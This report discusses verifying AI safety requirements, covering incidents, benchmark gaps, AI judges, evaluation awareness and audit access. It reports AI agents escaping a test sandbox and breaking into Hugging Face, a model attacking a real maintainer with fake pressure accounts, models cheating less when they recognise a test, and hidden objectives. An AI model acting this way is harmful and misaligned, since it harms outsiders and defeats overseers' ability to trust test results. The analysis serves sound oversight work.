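Even these tests did not quite match the product. The red-teamers used the filter with earlier models. OpenAI also changed the filter's settings several times during the tests and later revised the policy behind it. OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results significantly, which is plausible but is the company's own prediction.

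### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

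OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards because the test was meant to measure the most the models could do. It ran without the filters, system prompts and automated review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it means that isolation and monitoring must provide most of the protection.

The most relevant monitors were not running either. OpenAI had built systems that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working, to look for misbehaviour. These covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company confirms that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident." The technical report similarly describes what the monitors would have caught had they been running. General security tools were active, and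 they did produce warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
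| 4–5 July | An internal service failed, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity again | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and connected them to the break-in the next day |

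OpenAI calculates that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so testing them on the same incident provides weaker evidence than testing them on a new one. Better detection also might not have led staff to stop the run, because the alert of 27 June reached people who could have acted on it and they let the run continue.

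OpenAI's new rules address this problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This requirement is much easier to test than a promise to monitor models, because an inspector can trigger an alert without notice and time the response. The evaluation group METR reported in October that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps as of late July.

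After the incident, OpenAI also tested how often a model would try to compromise computer systems outside its task. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software from an OpenAI product. This suggests that product safeguards can change what an agent does. But the experiments were preliminary, and they changed the prompt and the software together, so they don't show how much the written instructions contributed.

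The test itself may have encouraged the agents to look for another way to succeed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message channel. The sepsis experiment also gave agents goals they could not meet, but the most harm those agents could do was write a bad program. The agents in July could reach real computer systems, so a company running such a test needs to give agents a safe way to stop.

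California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the reporting duty covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The public learned about the incident because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

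### When is a model "Critical"?

The break-in also raised the question of whether OpenAI should already have stopped developing the research model. Its framework has a "Critical" level above High, and the company promised to halt development of a model that reached Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

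Both Calvin and Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston thought the research model appeared to meet the definition. The agents had worked for days without human direction and combined several previously unknown flaws. But Johnston acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the flaws might not have included the most severe kind. At the time, OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

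The incident also makes it harder for OpenAI to reuse its defence from the Codex dispute. Johnston argued that a model that could break into Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards against misalignment should have applied. OpenAI might reply that only a few of its staff used the research model, while the framework's rule concerns large-scale internal use. That could be a fair reading of the text, but it would exempt the model that did the most damage.

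In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a different model, the then-unreleased Astra, might be Critical. It had already paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. After making this assessment about Astra on 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools.

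OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite could replace vague thresholds with ones that outsiders can test. It could also relax a rule just as that rule starts to apply. Comparing the results of applying the old and new versions to the July models would be a useful check.

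### California's complaint

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a provision that lets public authorities act against a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and impose penalties. Both laws are general and long predate the AI statute, SB 53, so a company may face legal consequences for an AI incident even if SB 53 did not require it to report the incident.

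The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls on its experiments, then used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and obstructed the investigation by withholding details. No court has ruled on these allegations.

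In its August technical report, OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. It accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in the report OpenAI attributes the discovery to an alert from its own security tool on 19 July.

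The previously unknown software flaws support OpenAI's argument that it could not have predicted the exact route. But the general risk was foreseeable. In February, OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that strong cyber capability could remove an obstacle to a model escaping or sabotaging internal research. By late May, staff had also seen agents get around their restrictions. The state has a stronger case that OpenAI should have stopped the evaluations in June or early July than that it should have predicted the attack on Hugging Face.

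### Grok and GPT-4o

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, bypassing the review process for such changes. The company therefore had a suitable procedure, but at least one person could get around it. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and add further checks. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice a bad instruction, provided that the published text is the one in use.

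In January 2026, after Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, X announced technical measures to stop its Grok account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues to the Grok chatbot and asked it to sexualise the images, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta declined similar requests.

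Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such images, so the restriction had some effect where X had announced it. Anyone who tested only that account might have concluded that the safeguard worked. The failure rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent between the two rounds, but the samples were small, so the fall could reflect a better filter or just chance. Failure rates this high would be very hard to defend under the EU's new ban on systems that lack safeguards to "reliably prevent" such images.

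In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's model specification already discouraged flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later acknowledged that its release process had no specific test for flattery and that some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The decision to release the update did not depend on whether the model followed the written rule.

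### The missing successes

Reported incidents are a biased sample because failures attract more attention than successes. When a filter stops someone from getting a nerve agent recipe, the company may record it, but outsiders probably won't hear about it. The alleged 80 losses of control at OpenAI are also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the company ran and how serious each case was.

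Companies that investigate and disclose more can look less safe. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A company that has disclosed no incidents may have better containment or may not have looked for them. Public incident counts are therefore a poor way to rank developers or estimate how often written requirements fail.

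None of these cases includes a clear example of a required AI safeguard stopping a real attack. The closest is Hugging Face, which detected the intruders and shut them out before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But Hugging Face was the victim and used its own ordinary security, not a safeguard that an AI safety rule required of OpenAI, and that security worked only after the agents had taken data.

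OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a better example of a written threshold changing what a company does. The new monitoring is expensive, using roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. But the July incident had also put OpenAI under heavy pressure to act, so it is hard to know how much the framework contributed. OpenAI has described the new safeguards in detail but has not reported a case in which they stopped an attack.

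A regulator could look for cases where safeguards work without waiting for a company to announce them. For the weapons rule, it could send disguised requests through ordinary accounts, record which ones the product blocked, and ask the company to find all of them in its logs. The blocking record would show whether the safeguard was running and how much it caught, and the log search would show whether the company could detect the requests that got through.

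## Whether the tests measure what the requirement names

In July 2026, AISI found that a model it was testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it.

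Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this attack in simulation to find out why it happened. They resumed the task from a summary of the model's earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it continued the attack in every run they observed. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

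A test made up of questions could therefore have passed a model that went on to do the harm. Such a test lacks construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure the property it is said to measure. The questions measured whether Mythos 5 could recognise a harmful act, but a safety requirement concerns whether it commits one. In the replays, six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

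### Which risks have questions

Developers often report results on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) matched the 194,955 questions in six well-known benchmarks to the 22 capabilities and tendencies that the EU Code of Practice lists as sources of systemic risk. An AI model did the matching, after its choices had agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. One question could count towards several risks.

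| Capability or tendency in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Making false or unsupported statements ("hallucination") | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
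| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding, or failing to coordinate, with other AI systems | 0 |

The categories with many questions are also weaker than their counts suggest. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and are included only because a wrong answer is a false statement. A model would lose the mark whether it didn't know a fact or invented one. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human intent come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. Mythos 5 might well have passed them.

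The empty categories partly reflect the researchers' choice of six benchmarks, none of which is a dedicated test of hacking or weapons knowledge. Prandi and colleagues found in their survey that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio's biology tests, but these were not among the six. The study is good evidence that a developer can't satisfy the Code with well-known general benchmarks, but it gives little reason to think that nobody tests for the most serious risks.

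Specialised tests fill some of the gaps. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects evaluations that appear in recent system cards, including Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. It also cites WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge, and a 2026 AISI study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Cybench and WMDP are both from 2024, so the cyber and weapons categories were less empty than they appear in the table. Collusion between AI systems still seems to have little coverage, although the sepsis experiments of Srinivasan and colleagues are relevant to poor coordination. Repeating the count with the specialised tests included would be useful.

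A knowledge test like WMDP shows whether a model has enough dangerous knowledge to need a safeguard, but not whether the safeguard works. A model could answer every question correctly on the test and still refuse to give those answers to an attacker. Adding more questions would therefore not necessarily show whether a model meets the weapons rule.

### From the model to the product

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that a claim about a deployed product needs evidence from that level. They separate four levels: the trained model, its responses to fixed inputs, its conduct over a whole interaction, and the deployed system with its users and oversight. They write deployed behaviour as

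B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is what the developer builds around it (prompt, memory, tools and interface), and C is the context of use. Suppose two hospitals use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to it, and the other makes it ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. The two systems will behave differently, and no test of M alone can reveal the difference.

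To find out what existing benchmarks cover, two trained coders scored each one from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured) on eight dimensions:

| Dimension | What the benchmark would have to score | Example with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Whether the model clarifies an unclear request | Rifts |
| Steerability | Whether the user can control how the model reaches its answer | None |
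| Verification support | Whether the output helps the user check it | None |
| Retention | Whether the model keeps track of earlier turns | τ-bench |
| Grounding | Whether the model maintains a shared understanding with the user | Common Ground |
| Repair burden | How the work of correcting misunderstandings is shared | Common Ground |
| Personalisation | Whether the model applies what it knows about this user | CURATe |
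| Workflow realism | Whether the task resembles real work under real policies | τ-bench |

None of the 16 benchmarks scored any points for verification support, and only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools, got partial credit for steerability. The benchmarks that examine interaction each cover a different part of it.

This rubric is an odd fit for safeguards because it mostly concerns whether people can work well with an assistant and doesn't score resistance to attack. Some of the 16 benchmarks, such as Chatbot Arena, mainly rank models by which answers users prefer. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a rubric from another research tradition would produce a different audit. But their general argument doesn't depend on the rubric, and they also tested it directly by running three models with four sets of instructions across 180 conversations. One set, written to help users check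 the answers, raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for verification support from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four sets. With only about 15 conversations for each combination, the test could have missed small effects, but the difference between these two models is very large.

A fair objection is that tests of the model alone are cheap, repeatable and easy to compare between companies, whereas every product is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that researchers can compare models in the same fixed setup, and that each result should state which configurations it covers. That would help only if outsiders could tell which configuration a company is serving, which they usually can't at present.

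### Errors that leave no trace in the score

One way to check a benchmark is to alter its questions and see whether the score changes. It should stay about the same when a question is only reworded, and change when the question's meaning does. Li, Fan and Zhuang (*Auditing the Audit*, 2026) ran such checks on five safety benchmarks with two small models. They also recorded every fault they found in their own software, and several of these faults had produced results that looked publishable.

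The worst case involved CrowS-Pairs, a test that gives a model two sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The software counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a model that scored 99 per cent had chosen the stereotype almost every time. A reader could easily mistake that score for excellent fairness.

In another case, the program altered the answer labels in two benchmarks but did not pass the change to the part that did the scoring. The model would have appeared perfectly stable because it was answering the same question twice. In a third, a program that picked out answers by searching for patterns in the text could not read 56 per cent of one model's answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and marked them all wrong. The fourth fault was to treat each original question and its altered version as unrelated, which made the error bars unreliable.

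Even when evaluation software works correctly, its results can be ambiguous. On BBQ, a test of social bias, one model's answers stayed the same when the demographic groups in a question were swapped. A perfectly fair model would give this result, but so would a model that was guessing. This model scored 34 per cent on questions with three options, close to the 33 per cent expected from chance.

Li, Fan and Zhuang introduced one of the faults while repairing another. Their study covers one set of software, so it can't show how common such faults are, and they do not conclude that any of the five benchmarks is invalid. They ask anyone who gives governments benchmark results as evidence to publish a log of the errors they found, including each wrong number and how much the repair changed it. The request seems modest, and without such a log, a regulator who received the 99 per cent figure would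 have had no reason to doubt it.

### When the judge is wrong

AI judges score most large safety tests and are another source of error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four AI judges with those of people on answers that four open-weight models gave under five kinds of attack. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

That figure is for hard cases, because the researchers asked people to label only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Labelling every plain refusal would have used up their budget. Judges would do much better on a normal mixture of answers. Of the 6,642 flagged answers, people rated 5,205 harmless. (The paper swaps the matching percentages, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) Because people saw only flagged answers, the study also can't show how many harmful answers the first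 judge missed, and such misses would make a weak safeguard look strong.

False alarms matter more as the number of attempts grows. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts is almost certain to get at least one "success" without getting a harmful answer. Tests that allow many attempts therefore need a more accurate judge or a person who checks the successes, as Nasr and colleagues did. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also suggests multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. If the reported rate is 40 per cent and people confirm that half of the answers the judge flagged are harmful, the corrected rate is 20 per cent.

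*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge answers to reworded and translated requests. The model's agreement with people on unsafe answers was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple search for telltale words missed most of the unsafe answers. The more encouraging result may come from a stronger judge, easier answers, or both. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that AI judges are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Because error rates vary, testers need to measure their judge's rate on a sample of answers from their own test, including some that the judge passed as safe.

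### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often recognise a safety test even though nobody designed them to, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, could detect an emissions test only because engineers wrote software to do it.

Researchers have three main ways to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. They can read its chain of thought for remarks about being tested, but this misses a model that notices and writes nothing. They can examine its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on this activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones in each of six models. They can also show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test.

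Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues took the last approach with 12 models and 746 transcripts from tests and real use. They measured the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. However, all the models tended to rate real conversations as more natural if Claude had written the replies, so the choice of transcripts could change the rankings. A model that can identify a test when asked also may not do so unprompted during a task.

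The latest rates of evaluation awareness come from Anthropic's examination of its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this changed behaviour, or in which direction.

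Some models may behave very differently when they know they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53. A test that the models could recognise as a test would therefore have doubled the apparent improvement between versions, from 23 to 46 percentage points. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it tentative. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on what they do. Both findings could be true if the effect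 appears only in newer models, since the line barely changed Fable 5.1's behaviour either.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort a test of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web research benchmark and decrypted the answers, so its responses in those cases were not evidence of research skill.

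### Two readings of a good score

After the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs. The rates for the Anthropic models released after it were 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

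The later models may have learned to leave outsiders alone, or they may have become better at noticing when they were being tested on it. They were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Of the two explanations, only better alignment predicts good behaviour in real use.

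GPT-5.5 also delivered no malicious code, but this is less reassuring than the same result from Opus 5.5. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. A model that stops because of obstacles might attack once it is more capable or the target is easier.

Testers can respond in several ways when models detect that they are being tested, but none is a complete solution. They can make tests more realistic, for example by taking real conversations and having the new model rewrite the last reply, though Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remain. They can publish a measure of test awareness beside each safety score. If they have access to a model's internals, they can also try to suppress that awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument*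 describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when tested, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. Testers sometimes decline to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that would not issue an alignment assessment because the model's output so often mentioned being tested.

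### Failures count for more than clean results

Testing can still be useful despite these problems, as the July incident shows. AISI's test had a serious flaw because the model could reach the real internet, and nobody could be sure what the model took to be real. AISI still observed behaviour that it called "possible, sustained, and new".

A model may misbehave in a test because it believes that nothing there is real. This is a reasonable worry about GPT-6 Astra, which attacked in 32 per cent of the simulated challenges and stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such failures as important evidence. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated while it attacked real people, so a model's belief that nobody can get hurt does little to protect anyone. Astra's attacks also broke its instructions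 whether or not the targets existed.

A failure that a person has confirmed is strong evidence that a model can behave this way and sometimes will, but much weaker evidence of how often customers will encounter the behaviour. Anthropic has discussed similar incidents in its own tests. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and notes that its products have safeguards those tests lacked.

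A test with no failures supports a much weaker conclusion, even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. If a model completes 300 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a product that handles a million such tasks would fail about 10,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the judge catches every failure.

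A clean result is more informative if testers first show that their test can detect a failure. For the weapons rule, if a copy of the model without its safeguards gives dangerous answers and the judge catches them, a clean result from the protected version is some evidence that the safeguards prevented such answers.

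## Who does the testing and what they can see

A tester can compare a chatbot's answers with and without its safeguards only if the developer supplies a copy without them. The terms agreed before an outside test starts therefore strongly affect what the test can show. These terms cover who chooses and pays the auditor, what the audit covers, what the auditor may see, who controls publication, and what happens after a bad finding.

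### The terms of an audit

Developers have most of the influence over these terms today. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside evaluators usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient, because it will want access to the next model. In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported more honestly once plants stopped choosing and paying them. Brundage and colleagues want AI to move away from developer payments too. They suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund, business customers or an industry levy could pay instead, but think there is too little evidence to choose between these options. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Financial auditors often consider their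 independence threatened when 10 or 15 per cent of their income comes from one client, but that limit would be hard to apply in AI because there are so few clients.

An accurate audit can still mislead if its scope is too narrow. An auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot withholds weapons advice, but not examine a preview version for business partners that has weaker filters. Or the filters might be excellent, but the model's weights might be easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal models, computing hardware and decision-making.

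They propose that the company's board receive the full report and that the public receive a summary the auditor certifies as fair. The company could correct factual errors before publication. If it refused the auditor access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. A favourable finding would lapse when the product changed enough to undermine it.

### Levels of access

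Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The last two columns here apply them to the weapons rule:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can help establish | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends requests and reads the answers | Whether attackers with a stated budget got a recipe | Whether the model or a filter refused, and why |
| Grey-box | Also sees some of the system's workings, such as its chain of thought | Whether the model wrote that the request was dangerous, or that it suspected a test | Anything the model noticed but did not write down |
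| White-box | Also gets the weights, the architecture and all internal activity | Which internal signals accompany a refusal, and what happens when the auditor alters them | Whether those signals mean what the auditor thinks |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs, internal documents and versions without safeguards | Whether the company trained on the test questions, or kept the filter running | Anything missing from the records |

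Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three types, each of which includes the one before it. An auditor with all of a model's weights still could not tell whether the company had switched off its filter last month. Logs and staff interviews are more useful for finding that out.

Most evaluators get only black-box access, and those who see a model before release rarely have more than a few weeks to test it. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes change the model during a test, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy. Companies also often decline to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions, which could make the test unreliable for the next model.

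Seth and Sankarapu cite several findings that suggest deeper access is worthwhile. In one exercise, teams searched for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model, and teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team denied access to the data. In another study, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, such a classifier would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real case, so an auditor would still need to investigate what it flagged.

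### Twenty-one provisions and the access they assume

In a May 2026 position paper, Seth and Sankarapu examine whether outside evaluators can get the access they would need to check what governance texts expect of developers. They rate 21 entries, of which 17 are laws, guidelines and other government or international instruments. The other four are included for comparison: a vetoed Californian bill, a 2019 OECD recommendation, a United Nations resolution and companies' own safety frameworks.

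For each entry, they identified what the text explicitly requires, what must be true of the model for that requirement to be meaningful, what evidence the text accepts, and what level of access that evidence assumes, which they call A. They compared A with V, the highest level of access that groups such as AISI and METR could routinely obtain under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. The "audit gap" is the difference between A and V.

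| Rating | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Green | V is at least as high as A | None in full |
| Green and amber | Evaluators can check some claims but not others | Singapore's generative AI framework and its AI Verify tests |
| Amber | V is below A, but special access arrangements could close the gap | AI Act Article 55; EU Code of Practice; two American NIST frameworks; texts from Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, China, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates; Council of Europe convention; OECD recommendation; company frameworks |
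| Red | V is below A, and evaluators do not have the necessary access at scale | AI Act Articles 14, 16 and 43; California's SB 53; the vetoed SB 1047 |
| Not rated | | United Nations resolution 78/265 |

The ratings don't consistently follow this formula. Eight of the amber entries, including the Code of Practice, accept evidence that needs only black-box access, which evaluators already have, so they should be green. Article 55 and SB 53 have the same access level in the table, black-box plus documents, but one is amber and the other red.

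This seems to be because the ratings also depend on what Seth and Sankarapu think a text implies. SB 53 explicitly requires only a published account of how a company assesses catastrophic risk. They argue that this account means little unless the company can show that its model has no hidden objectives, so they rate the law on that harder task. They acknowledge that a company can comply without showing this, and that legislators may have deliberately settled for documented procedures. The red rating is therefore better read as a warning about what SB 53's reports can prove than as a finding that the law requires impossible evidence.

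They also checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and relied on summaries for the rest. Their sensitivity analysis refers to four red entries, apparently because it counts SB 1047 twice. The table is useful for seeing where outside checking is likely to be weak, but the number of entries in each colour doesn't mean much.

### Can a behavioural test verify an absence?

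The paper's central claim is that behavioural tests cannot rule out things a model could hide, such as a secret objective or a tendency to deceive. This claim doesn't depend on the ratings.

A behavioural test cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective, but it can still be informative. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has one. If the test would expose half of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If it would expose only one in a hundred, the chance falls only to about 9.9 per cent. The test's value therefore depends on how well models can hide their objectives, and recent models' ability to recognise tests is a reason to expect less from it.

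The same arithmetic applies to evidence from inside the model, since a classifier can also miss a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the strongest objection to their proposal. They respond by requiring three kinds of evidence that would be hard to fake together: a classifier that detects the relevant internal signal, an experiment showing that altering the components involved changes the model's behaviour, and a comparison showing that the signal appeared during safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three inside a secure computing environment and publish the result, even if it was a failure.

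They think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest models, which worry regulators most. They say they would change their minds if behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release without help from internal evidence, or if internal evidence did no better in pilots than good behavioural tests.

For now, the claim is convincing only for models that are good at concealment. It doesn't affect most of the weapons rule, because whether a chatbot gives out a recipe is a matter of behaviour.

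### How much assurance an audit gives

After its first year of work, Britain's AI institute wrote in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. It described them as snapshots. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell a snapshot from something stronger:

| Level | Length | Access | Should detect | Could miss |
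|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system with its filters on or off, its chain of thought, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice, deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked results, rules that staff ignore | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs |
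| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

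They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and thought level 2 could follow by mid-year with enough investment. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

The levels make it harder to pass off a short test as a thorough audit. A level 1 auditor who found nothing would report finding no evidence of a danger in three weeks of testing, and readers would know that the auditor had largely taken the company's word for the rest. But the "should detect" column is a prediction, which a regulator could check by planting faults in a test product and its records and counting how many auditors at each level found. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that do such assessments and could gain from more demand for them. That is a good reason to run the check, though it doesn't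 make the proposal wrong.

### Reviews against a company's own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) made an earlier, narrower proposal. The reviewer would assess only whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such reviews.

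No single type of firm is well suited to reviewing whether an AI company follows its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues rate the four big accounting firms highly for compliance work and handling secrets but low for AI expertise, while specialist evaluators such as METR know the technology but have no experience of compliance reviews. They suggest using both types together. The reviewer could turn the framework into a list of specific controls and check each one, which would also expose promises too vague to check. If someone had done this at OpenAI before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the argument over what its framework required might have come up early enough to settle.

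They describe three versions of a review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluator | Accounting firm and subject experts |
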